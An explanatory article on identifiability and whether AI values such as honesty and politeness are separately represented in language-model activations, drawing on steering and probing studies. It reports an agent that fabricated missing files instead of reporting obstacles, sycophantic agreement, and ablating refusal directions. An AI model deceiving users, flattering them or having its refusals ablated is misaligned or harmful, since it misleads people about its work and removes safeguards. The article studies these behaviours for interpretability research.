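# Whether distinct values can be identified as separate representations inside neural networks

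## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Between reading text and writing it, the model computes long lists of numbers, and interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what those numbers represent. Since about 2023, a good part of that research has looked for values. Researchers report a direction for honesty, security or fairness inside a model, and show that pushing the numbers along that direction changes the model's behaviour. Does such a result mean that the model has a separate representation of honesty, or only that the researchers have found something that correlates with honesty? Part of the answer has to come from experiments, and part from the mathematics of identifiability, a concept from statistics.

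A recent case shows the difficulty. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent built on Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, jobs with an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file. The agent could report the obstacle or cover it up, for instance by making up the missing file. From 1,500 training runs, half honest and half deceptive, the researchers took the network's internal numbers at the steps before the agent had visibly done either. For each of five kinds of job, they subtracted the average over the deceptive runs from the average over the honest runs, then averaged the five results so that no one kind would dominate. When they added the resulting vector to the model's computation in runs that a detector had flagged as heading for deception, 56.0% of the selected deceptive runs ended honestly instead.

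That vector may not represent honesty alone, because the two sets of runs differ in more than honesty. An honest run in this set-up leads up to telling the user that the job failed, and a deceptive one leads up to an apparent success. So the runs probably also differ in how far the model is geared to winning the user's approval, and perhaps in politeness. Subtracting averages keeps all of these differences. The vector might work because it raises honesty, because it reduces approval-seeking, or both, and the figure of 56% is consistent with all three explanations.

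Researchers have found blends of this kind. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, studied sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The paper built a direction against sycophancy by subtracting the average for agreement from the average for disagreement. On topics where the model had agreed with whichever side the user took, the direction cut agreement by 89%. It also cut agreement with plainly correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. A test that used only false statements would have missed this second effect, because the model already hardly ever agreed with them.

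### Reading and changing activations

An activation, written h, is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share a running activation vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). h typically holds thousands of numbers, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a unit vector in that space that someone has proposed as representing one concept.

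To find such a direction, researchers often start from contrast pairs, which are two texts meant to differ only in one concept. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) used sums such as 18 − 12 and independently varied whether the user's proposed answer was right and whether the reply contained praise like "You are brilliant". The simplest method is the difference in means, the average of h over texts that have the concept minus the average over texts that lack it. The alternative is to train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that predicts from h whether the concept is present, and use its weights as the direction. High accuracy is easy to achieve. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), an early and influential study, a single honesty vector correctly classified over 90% of unseen examples by whether the instructions asked for honesty or dishonesty.

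Steering adds a direction v to the activations h while the model runs, h' = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the part of h that lies along v, h' = h − (h·v)v. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found models that rated well-formed sentences as ungrammatical when the sentences described something immoral. Ablating a direction for moral goodness brought the grammar ratings closer to human ones, which suggests that the moral signal had been affecting the models' judgement of grammar.

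Many studies use one direction both to detect a value and to change it. *BACH-V* (2026), for instance, assumes that the direction that detects a value concept can also be used to change it. This assumption can fail. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) found that steering Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct worked best with vectors taken at the last token of the prompt, where probes for spontaneous deception did barely better than chance.

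Luikham also compared the directions for instructed and uninstructed deception. Similarity between directions is usually measured by the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Measured over the response tokens, the cosine was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. The two directions clearly have something in common, though they are about sixty degrees apart. Either one can be used to suppress or induce deception in the other's prompts. The cosine does not determine which of them is *the* deception direction.

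According to *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026), a steering vector computed as a difference in means usually mixes several aspects of meaning and style in one direction. The paper cites an earlier finding that steering a model with a "happiness" vector could make it comply with harmful requests.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Behind all these methods stands a claim about how networks store concepts. Let c be the list of concept strengths in a text, with c₁ for honesty, c₂ for politeness and so on. The linear representation hypothesis, in the form that Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, give it, says that

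h = Ac,

where A is a fixed matrix, the mixing matrix. Its i-th column, aᵢ, is the direction of concept i. Written out, h = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + …, so a text that becomes one unit more honest and changes in no other respect moves its activation by a₁, whatever the text is about. The appeal of contrast pairs follows at once. The difference between two activations is A times the difference between their concept lists, and if the lists differ in honesty alone, what remains is a multiple of a₁.

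There is some reason to expect this structure. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) proved that, in a simplified model of next-word prediction, the training objective and the tendencies of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, together favour storing concepts linearly. How well the result applies to real networks remains open, and researchers disagree about what the hypothesis says. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) splits it into two claims, that the network stores features linearly and that a linear operation can read them out. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends that anyone making such a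 claim name the model, the place in the network, the feature and the range of texts, whereas a claim like "honesty is a direction in language models" names only the feature.

The number of dimensions a signal occupies can vary widely between models. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) compared models that had been fine-tuned on wrong answers. The resulting signal spread over many dimensions in the Gemma-2 family but was close to one-dimensional in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

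Even if h = Ac holds exactly, the equation does not specify which concepts c contains. A researcher observes only h and has to infer both A and c from it. Identifiability concerns whether h is enough to determine them.

### Identifiability and its three grades

A quantity is identifiable if no two different settings of it produce the same evidence. If someone knows only that two numbers add up to 10, the sum is identifiable but the numbers are not, since 3 and 7 fit as well as 4 and 6. Learning the sum again, or more precisely, does not help. A lack of identifiability therefore differs from ordinary statistical uncertainty, which shrinks with more data.

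The settings that fit the same evidence form an equivalence class. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers should state this class whenever they make a claim. Without it, they say, questions such as "Is this the honesty feature?" are too vague to answer. The class depends on what the researcher can observe and do. If two properties of a text, such as mood and topic or honesty and politeness, always change together in the data, a method can at best recover the pair.

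A toy network with two values and a two-number activation shows how much or how little the evidence can fix. Let c₁ be honesty and c₂ politeness, and let A have the rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). The honesty direction is then the first column, a₁ = (1, 0), and the politeness direction is the second, a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). A frank and fairly polite text with c = (2, 1) gives

h = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

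A smooth and evasive text with c = (0, 3) gives h = (1.8, 2.4). The analyst can see as many such activations as they like and tries to recover the two values from them.

If the analyst does not assume that the mixing is linear, the two values **cannot be identified at all**. A list whose first entry is honesty minus the square of politeness, and whose second is politeness, works as well as a list of the two values themselves, because a nonlinear formula can recover every h from it exactly. The same is true of any other reversible transformation of the two values, so nothing about honesty on its own is fixed. A well-known impossibility theorem describes this situation for unlabelled data.

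**Up to an invertible matrix.** Now let the analyst assume linearity. The curved scramblings drop out, but plenty of straight ones remain. Take d₁ = c₁ + c₂, which one might call "pleasant to deal with", and d₂ = c₁ − c₂, which one might call "bluntness". With the directions (0.8, 0.4) and (0.2, −0.4), the frank text, where d = (3, 1), comes out as

3·(0.8, 0.4) + 1·(0.2, −0.4) = (2.6, 0.8),

the same activation as before. The second text comes out right as well, and so does every other, because for any invertible matrix L the product Ac equals (AL)(L⁻¹c). An analyst with honesty and politeness and an analyst with pleasantness and bluntness will never disagree about a single activation. They will disagree about what the model represents separately. This grade is called linear identifiability. It does keep something: honesty is still there as a weighted sum of the recovered coordinates, and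 a linear probe with good labels could find it.

With further assumptions, the analyst may be able to rule out every mixture and identify the values **up to permutation and scaling**. The order of the coordinates and the scale of each one remain undetermined, so the analyst might report ten times politeness first and half of honesty second. The scale can also be negative, in which case the coordinate for honesty rises as honesty falls. These ambiguities are harmless because each coordinate still changes with only one value.

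| Grade | A list that fits | Frank text, c = (2, 1) | Evasive text, c = (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | c₁ − c₂², c₂ | (1, 1) | (−9, 3) |
| Up to an invertible matrix | c₁ + c₂, c₁ − c₂ | (3, 1) | (3, −3) |
| Up to permutation and scaling | 10c₂, ½c₁ | (10, 1) | (30, 0) |

In the middle row, both texts score 3 on the first coordinate, although only one is honest. A lie detector that treated this coordinate as the honesty direction would classify both as honest.

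Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove two results, one for each of the two better grades, about a method that works on differences between paired activations. Given linearity and enough variation in the data, the method recovers the concepts up to an invertible matrix. Recovering them up to permutation and scaling also requires that the method explain each difference with as few concepts as possible and that the concepts change in sufficiently varied combinations. Real networks also probably represent far more concepts than there are numbers in h, which makes them harder than the toy example. The proof avoids this problem by covering only the concepts that vary within the pairs.

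### Finding the true factor and finding the same thing twice

The word "identifiability" refers to two different properties, and papers often shift from one to the other. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. Structural identifiability means that every best-fitting solution of a method matches some true underlying factor, up to a stated ambiguity such as permutation and scaling. Statistical identifiability means that the best-fitting solutions match each other, again up to a stated ambiguity. If a method reports an honesty direction, structural identifiability means that it has found the true honesty direction, while statistical identifiability means that it would report the same direction if run again.

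If two runs both match the truth, they must also match each other. In the linear case, suppose one run returns M₁c and another returns M₂c, where c is the true list and both matrices only reorder and rescale. The first result then equals M₁M₂⁻¹ times the second, and M₁M₂⁻¹ also only reorders and rescales. So if two runs disagree, at least one has missed the truth. This can happen with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) points out that the same autoencoder trained twice on the same data can learn different concepts. The paper treats agreement between runs as a bare minimum, and one that researchers can measure even though nobody has the true list of a language model's concepts to compare with.

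The converse does not hold, because every run can produce the same result without that result matching the process behind the data. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. If y = x² and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has slope 1 and meets the vertical axis at −1/6. With enough data, every run will find that line, even though the true relationship is a curve.

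Difference in means has the same weakness, even though it involves no chance and always gives the same result on the same texts. In the toy network, suppose the honest texts in a collection exceed the dishonest ones on average by 1 unit of honesty and also by half a unit of politeness, because whoever wrote them made the honest speakers nicer. The difference in means is then 1·(1, 0) + 0.5·(0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 0.4). Its cosine with the true honesty direction is about 0.96, which would look like a success to anyone who could compute it. But steering along it adds half a unit of politeness for every unit of honesty, and repeating the calculation on the same texts would not reveal this flaw in them.

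### Which values

Researchers who study several values at once need a list of candidates, and they mostly take it from one of two psychological theories. The first is Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses the version with ten values: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, where neighbouring values have compatible motives (such as power and achievement) and opposite values conflict (such as security and stimulation). A finer version has twenty values, and *Steering Geometry* (2026) extracts a direction for each. The second is Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral judgement to a handful of innate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. As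 *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) explains, the theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, will group together, as will loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind people into groups. Both theories therefore predict how values relate to each other, and researchers can compare those predictions with the angles between the values' directions in a model.

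The names given to directions need checking, because a direction named after a value may respond to the word rather than the value. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) lists directions from Llama-3.1-8B with the moral foundation that a language model assigned to each. Human reviewers then checked these labels. One direction is labelled "Authority", and the texts that activate it most strongly include a line about a planning manager at the Utah Transit Authority.

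A value concept is an evaluative notion, such as honesty, security or moral goodness, that a network can represent whether or not it acts on it. A held value is one that regularly shapes what the model chooses. For example, a model needs the concept of honesty to write a convincing swindler, but having that concept doesn't show that honesty shapes the model's own choices.

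## What it means for two values to be represented separately

A network that can write both an honest character and a polite one must represent something about honesty and something about politeness. To say that it represents them separately is a stronger claim, and it can mean at least five things:

1. Readability: some formula applied to the activation h gives the strength of honesty, and another gives the strength of politeness.
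2. Linear independence: neither value's direction is a multiple of the other's. In a larger set, no direction is a weighted sum of the rest.
3. Orthogonality: the two directions stand at right angles, so their dot product is 0.
4. Disentanglement: each value has its own coordinate, a number that changes with that value and no other.
5. Separate control: someone can change either value inside the network and leave the other as it was.

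No two of these are equivalent, and activations of only two numbers are enough to show it.

### Two directions at sixty degrees

Let honesty have the direction v₁ = (1, 0) and politeness the direction v₂ = (1/2, √3/2). Both have length 1, and the angle between them is 60 degrees, so their dot product is 0.5. They are linearly independent but not orthogonal. As before, a text has the activation h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂.

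The obvious way to measure politeness is to take the dot product of h with the politeness direction itself. This naive readout gives

v₂·h = 0.5c₁ + c₂,

so it counts half of the honesty as politeness. When a researcher steers by adding v₁ to h, the naive readout of politeness rises by 0.5, as if the model could not become more honest without also becoming more polite. But the new activation is (c₁ + 1)v₁ + c₂v₂, and c₂ has not moved. The spill-over is in the measurement.

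A different pair of readouts avoids the error. Take w₁ = (1, −1/√3) and w₂ = (0, 2/√3). Then

w₁·v₁ = 1, w₁·v₂ = 1/2 − 1/2 = 0,
w₂·v₁ = 0, w₂·v₂ = 1,

and so w₁·h = c₁ and w₂·h = c₂ for every text. These are the dual readouts of the pair. Each stands at right angles to the *other value's direction*, and that is all it takes to remove the cross-talk. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* draws the same picture with "cat" and "happy" as the two features, and states the general rule: a feature's direction has to be nearly orthogonal to the readouts of other features, while the directions themselves may overlap.

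The literature often sets a stricter requirement, that the features' directions be orthogonal. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), features whose directions are not orthogonal are entangled, and only orthogonal features can change independently. This is true only under the naive readout, which measures each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's own direction. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) makes the more careful claim that orthogonality guarantees only that a dot-product readout picks up no cross-talk.

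Ablation also goes wrong on this pair, though less obviously. A text with one unit of each value has h = (1.5, 0.87). Ablating v₁ removes 1.5 units, because politeness contributes half a unit along v₁. This leaves −0.5v₁ + v₂, so politeness is unchanged but honesty has fallen from 1 to −0.5 instead of 0. To remove only honesty, the researcher would have to subtract (w₁·h)v₁. This requires the dual readout w₁, which depends on the politeness direction as well.

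Overlap between two directions amplifies noise when they are read separately. The dual readouts of two unit directions at an angle θ have length 1/sin θ, and any noise in the activation grows in proportion. The factor is 1.15 at 60 degrees, 5.8 at 10 degrees, and 57 at 1 degree. Two directions can therefore be linearly independent and still be hard to read separately in practice. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that features can have almost parallel directions and still be recoverable to within a chosen tolerance. It also proves that if directions and readouts must all have length 1 and the recovery must be nearly exact, each readout has to coincide with its direction and different features have to be orthogonal.

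### Readable, independent, orthogonal, disentangled

If values can occur at any strength and in any combination, a linear readout can recover each one exactly if and only if their directions are linearly independent. Real texts don't contain every combination, so two values that always rise and fall together in the test texts could share one direction, and a probe would still read both perfectly.

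Values can also be read separately without being linearly independent if they are sparse, meaning that each text expresses only a few of the possible concepts. For example, three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero, so they aren't linearly independent. But if they represent three values and every text expresses just one of them, at strength 1, the dot products are 1 for the value that is present and −0.5 for the two that are absent, so a threshold can identify which one is present. This fails for a text that expresses all three equally, because its activation is zero. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that, with m features of which at most k occur at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for linear readouts. Because this number grows only logarithmically with m, a network can hold far more readable values than it has dimensions,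 and they can't all be linearly independent.

Disentanglement is a property of a list of numbers. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual intuition as one coordinate per factor, but adds that no formal definition is widely accepted and that existing scores do not always agree on which representations qualify. Two values can have orthogonal directions without being disentangled. With the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, for example, both numbers in the activation depend on both values. Conversely, a researcher can compute w₁·h and w₂·h for the 60-degree pair and get a perfectly disentangled list, although the directions in the network still overlap. Anyone claiming disentanglement therefore has to specify whether they mean the network's own numbers or numbers computed from them.

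Finding two value directions nearly at right angles is also weaker evidence of separate representation than it seems. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes how researchers first took near-orthogonality as a sign that a model keeps unrelated concepts apart, until others pointed out that random concepts are also nearly orthogonal. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 0.016. A tiny cosine between "honesty" and "fairness" could therefore arise even if both directions were meaningless.

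### Changing one value and leaving the other alone

Whether someone can change honesty on its own depends on how the rest of the network uses the activation. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) assume that the network reads each feature along that feature's own direction, as in the naive readout of the 60-degree example. Under that assumption, they prove an upper limit on how far an intervention on one feature distorts the output. The intervention's contribution to this limit grows with δ², the squared size of the change, times the sum of the feature's squared dot products with all other features. That product is 0.25 for a one-unit change to one feature of the 60-degree pair and zero for an orthogonal pair.

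They then built a model to fit the assumption. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 directions for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with a penalty on overlap between directions, and fine-tuned the model around it. When they replaced the feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model turned a sum about Mike's letters into one about Aquaman's and gave the right answer, 624. The penalty made such swaps more isolated and did not significantly change accuracy on school mathematics. The autoencoder trained without the penalty had the largest overlaps, so these features did not become orthogonal on their own. The experiment is good evidence that orthogonality helps in a network trained to use it, but it is little evidence about networks without that training.

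*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect good networks to represent concepts orthogonally. It concerns image models that must recognise familiar concepts in new combinations. In its proof, changing one concept moves the embedding along the weights of that concept's own classifier, at right angles to the moves for other concepts. The naive readout would then be correct. But the result depends on how the classifiers have to generalise, and a language model might handle honesty and politeness without meeting that requirement.

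Two values whose directions are exactly orthogonal at one layer can still interact at the next. Suppose that h = (x, y), with honesty along x and politeness along y, and that the next layer adds max(0, x − 1) to y. Ablating honesty leaves politeness unchanged at the first layer but lowers it at the next layer in every text where x was above 1. Where x was 1 or less, the ablation doesn't affect politeness at either layer, so a test using only such texts would miss the connection.

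Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, observed this in real models. They studied how chat models refuse harmful requests. One direction, v, was the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts. They used gradient descent to find a second direction, r, that also controls refusal, subject to r·v = 0. At any single layer, ablating v cannot change the dot product of r with the activation x, because r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x. They then measured the cosine between the activations and each direction at every layer, on 128 harmful instructions. Ablating r reduced the presence of v in the later layers, and ablating v reduced the presence of r.

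They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one does not change the cosine similarity between the activation and the other at any layer studied. They added a penalty for such changes to their search and found several refusal directions that nearly satisfy the condition, including one in Gemma 2 2B that barely interacts with v.

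The definition can only require the cosine to stay nearly the same, because ablating one direction can shorten the activation and so change its cosine with the other, even when the two are orthogonal. If h = (3, 4), its cosine with the first axis is 0.6. Ablating the second axis leaves (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 although the first coordinate is still 3. The effect is small in a space with thousands of dimensions, where one direction makes up little of the activation. The definition also measures each concept by the concept's own direction, so the 60-degree pair would fail it even if the network's later layers all used the dual readouts and changing one value left the other unchanged. Finally, the definition covers only ablation, so two directions could pass and still interact when someone adds one of them.

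### Twenty values in a plane

Schwartz's circle of values makes it doubtful that less overlap between representations is an improvement. *Steering Geometry* places 20 values around the circle at intervals of 18 degrees and sets the ideal similarity between two values k steps apart at cos(18° × k). Neighbours get 0.95, values five steps apart get 0, and opposites get −1. In the paper's ordering, Self-Direction: Thought (the freedom to develop one's own ideas) lies opposite Tradition.

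The 20 × 20 matrix of these similarities has rank 2. Number the values around the circle, and the formula for the cosine of a difference gives

cos(18°(i − j)) = cos(18°i)·cos(18°j) + sin(18°i)·sin(18°j).

The right-hand side is the dot product of the two-number vectors (cos 18°i, sin 18°i) and (cos 18°j, sin 18°j). Any 20 unit directions with exactly these similarities must lie in one plane, however many dimensions the network has. A model that matched the theory perfectly would therefore have 20 distinct value directions, of which no more than two could be linearly independent.

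If a network represented 20 values as directions evenly spaced around a circle in a plane, tests on pairs would not reveal how strongly the values depend on each other. Of the 190 pairs, all but the ten pairs of opposites are linearly independent, and 20 are orthogonal. But the full set is far from independent, because the readings of any two values that are not opposites determine the other 18. Adding the directions of a value's two neighbours, for example, gives 1.9 times its own direction. Steering towards Self-Direction: Thought would shift the reading of every other value except Power: Dominance and Benevolence: Caring, which are five steps away on either side. Dual readouts, which each respond to one value and ignore the others, could separate only two values in a plane. Any linear readout that gives 1 for Tradition's direction gives −1 for the opposite direction, Self-Direction: Thought.

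*Steering Geometry* subtracts the average of the 20 directions before comparing them, so the original directions could also share a component outside the plane, which would raise the number of dimensions to at most three. The paper does not predict a perfect match, because psychologists recover the circle only approximately from questionnaires. Real models fall well short of a perfect match. Small departures from the plane could still make the 20 directions linearly independent, but only in the weak sense that two directions one degree apart are independent.

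Separateness may not be the right requirement, because under the theory a change in one value should carry over to the rest. *Steering Geometry* scores steering methods higher when they strengthen neighbouring values and suppress opposing ones. A fall in Tradition after steering towards independent thought would therefore improve a method's score, even though it shows that the method did not control the two values separately.

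In a perfect circle, however, opposing values would have opposite directions, which cancel when added. The model would represent someone who cherishes both tradition and thinking for oneself the same way as someone who cares about neither, so it could not represent the conflict between the two. Schwartz's theory describes which values people tend to pursue together, but this does not make the concepts inseparable, and writing good fiction requires representing the exceptions as well as the tendency. A plane for the common pattern plus a specific part for each value would work better than either a perfect circle or 20 directions at right angles.

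One can also treat the plane itself as the unit. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to work out sums like "two days after Monday". They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Monday can't be changed in such a model without affecting Tuesday, but few people would call that a flaw. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved shapes for age, temperature and colour in Llama-3.1-8B. They argue more generally that interpretability should use geometric objects as basic units, as well as single directions.

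Values are only partly comparable to weekdays. A date falls on one day, so it has one position on the circle, while a text can express several values at once, and its activation is their sum. Under the test of Engels and colleagues, a plane of value readings might even separate into two independent axes. If the readings formed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, some rotation would always yield such axes, perhaps matching Schwartz's opposing groups of values: openness against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. If the cloud were perfectly round, every rotation would yield independent axes, and the data would give no reason to prefer one pair over another.

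### A shared component of goodness

Values might also overlap because they are all good things. Let g be a direction for goodness in general, and let honesty have the direction g + s₁ and politeness g + s₂, where g, s₁ and s₂ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The cosine between the two values is then 1/2, as with the 60-degree pair. If g were three times as long, the cosine would be 0.9. In both cases s₁·h equals the strength of honesty and s₂·h equals the strength of politeness, so a readout that ignores g can tell them apart without error.

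Steering towards honesty doesn't change the reading of politeness, but it increases general goodness (g). Any part of the network that responds to g will therefore react as it would to politeness. Cho and colleagues found that moral content shifted grammar ratings, which is the kind of effect we would expect from this. So honesty and politeness can be separate for one part of the network but combined for another.

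It is also unclear how many concepts the example contains. The activation is

h = c₁(g + s₁) + c₂(g + s₂) = (c₁ + c₂)g + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂.

The description on the left has two overlapping values, while the one on the right has three orthogonal concepts, one of which, goodness, always equals the sum of the other two. Both descriptions fit every activation. Texts that are good in some third way, such as an account of a rescue, could help decide between them.

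Researchers sometimes make the choice without drawing attention to it. Subtracting the average direction, as *Steering Geometry* does, removes g. With 20 values built like these two, every cosine would be 0.5 before the subtraction and about −0.05 after it. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) similarly splits the direction of a single concept into a part shared by all settings and a part specific to each, and forces the two to be orthogonal. The paper presents this constraint as a helpful inductive bias and does not assume that the true parts are orthogonal. The split still helped prediction in a test where they were not. The split versions stayed above 99% accuracy, while the best method with a single direction reached 95.8%.

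### One value or several

It is uncertain how many moral values there are to separate. *Steering Geometry* uses the revised Moral Foundations Theory, which has six foundations and splits what earlier versions called fairness into equality and proportionality. Suppose a model stores these two at right angles and a researcher's fairness direction lies halfway between them. An argument for equal bonuses and an argument for paying the best workers more would both score 0.71 on fairness. The researcher could read this direction and use it as a summary, but could not use it to distinguish two people who disagree about what is fair.

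Fairness fails linear independence when tested together with its two parts, but this is not a fault in the model, because nothing could be fair without being fair in some respect. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) excludes such cases with a condition from earlier work by Park and colleagues, which counts two concepts as causally separable if every combination of their values is well defined. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) instead requires that an intervention on one concept does not affect the distribution of the other. The two conditions can give different results for values such as honesty and politeness. People can be honest and rude, or polite and dishonest, so this pair meets the first condition, but it may fail the second because making someone more honest may well make them less polite. In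 this line of work, separable concepts correspond to orthogonal directions only under a suitably chosen way of measuring angles.

A composite can still be separate from things outside it. Locatello and colleagues note that disentanglement extends to groups of factors, so morality could occupy six coordinates that are mixed with one another but unaffected by grammar. Refusal has turned out to be composite in this sense. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model they tested, where earlier work had described a single direction. Ablating that single direction had suppressed refusal well enough, but this result did not reveal that there were others.

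## Why unlabelled data cannot single out the separate factors

A researcher who measures the angle between the directions for fairness and honesty has already decided to look for those two values. Unsupervised disentanglement is a less arbitrary approach, in which an algorithm tries to find the factors that vary separately in a huge number of unlabelled activations. The algorithm needs a criterion for separateness, usually statistical independence, which means that knowing the strength of one factor gives no information about the strength of another.

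Assuming the factors are independent rules out some rival descriptions. In the toy network, let honesty c₁ and politeness c₂ be independent, each with variance 1. The pair (c₁ + c₂, c₂) fits every activation as well as (c₁, c₂) does, but its coordinates have a correlation of 0.71. The analyst can therefore reject that pair, though other mixtures pass the same test.

### Two Gaussian factors turned by 45 degrees

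Suppose that c₁ and c₂ are independent and that each follows the standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Turn the axes by 45 degrees:

d₁ = (c₁ + c₂)/√2, d₂ = (c₂ − c₁)/√2.

Each new coordinate has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence, so (d₁, d₂) has the same distribution as (c₁, c₂). Geometrically, the cloud of points is round, so rotating it leaves it looking the same. The frank text from the earlier example moves from (2, 1) to (2.12, −0.71), which is the same distance from the centre.

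But each new coordinate mixes honesty and politeness. One more unit of honesty raises d₁ by 0.71 and lowers d₂ by 0.71, and one more unit of politeness raises both.

The activations cannot show which pair of directions is right. The original pair, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), produces a Gaussian cloud whose two coordinates have variances of 1.36 and 0.64 and a covariance of 0.48. The rotated pair, (1.13, 0.57) and (−0.28, 0.57), produces the same cloud. Those three figures fully describe a Gaussian cloud centred on zero, but the mixing matrix A has four entries, so the angle of rotation remains undetermined however many activations the analyst collects. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe this as an old problem of factor analysis.

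### When the mixing can take any form

The example depends on the Gaussian's round shape. Other shapes help identify the factors if the mixing is linear, but the shape hardly matters if the activation can depend on the factors through any smooth, reversible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are then always infinitely many solutions, which differ by more than trivial changes in order or scale.

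Their argument includes a construction that works for any two random variables x₁ and x₂. Keep x₁ as it is. Replace x₂ by its percentile among all cases that share the same x₁:

g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ given X₁ = x₁).

Whatever x₁ is, the percentile of x₂ among the values that occur with that x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the percentile is independent of x₁. No information is lost, because x₁ and the percentile together determine x₂.

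In the toy network, the construction turns the frank text's activation from (2.6, 0.8) into (2.6, 0.43) and the evasive text's from (1.8, 2.4) into (1.8, 0.995). Over all texts the two new coordinates are independent, but the first is still the activation's first number, the mixture c₁ + 0.6c₂. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*, call it absurd that, judged by independence alone, any observed variable could count as one of the underlying factors. They describe the nonlinear problem as "seriously unidentifiable" when the observations are independent draws from one distribution.

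Restricting the mixing function makes the factors partly identifiable. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that two factors can be determined up to a rotation if the function is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles locally, and some further assumptions hold. But because the rotation is unknown, a recovered factor could still be a mixture of honesty and politeness.

### The theorem of 2019

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this into a direct statement about disentanglement. Their argument has four premises:

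1. The method sees only the observations (images in their case, activations here) and never the factors.
2. There are at least two factors. They are independent, and their distribution has a density.
3. Any function may connect the factors to the observations.
4. The method has no inductive bias that favours the true factors over others that fit equally well.

By Theorem 1, the second premise implies that there are infinitely many reversible functions f with two properties. If c is the list of factors, f(c) has exactly the same distribution as c, and the derivative of every coordinate of f with respect to every factor is non-zero almost everywhere. Changing any one factor therefore changes all the new coordinates, so c and f(c) are, in the paper's terms, completely entangled.

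The proof reduces every case to the Gaussian one. It builds f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, using that factor's own distribution function. The results are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value that has this percentile in a standard Gaussian. The results are independent standard Gaussians, and no factor has yet mixed with another.
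3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The cloud is round, so its distribution stays the same, but every coordinate now depends on every factor.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, which restores the original distribution.

By the chain rule, the derivative of the i-th new coordinate with respect to the j-th factor is the nonzero entry Qᵢⱼ times a few positive slopes, so it cannot be zero. The paper constructs a suitable matrix for every number between 0 and 0.5, which gives the infinite family.

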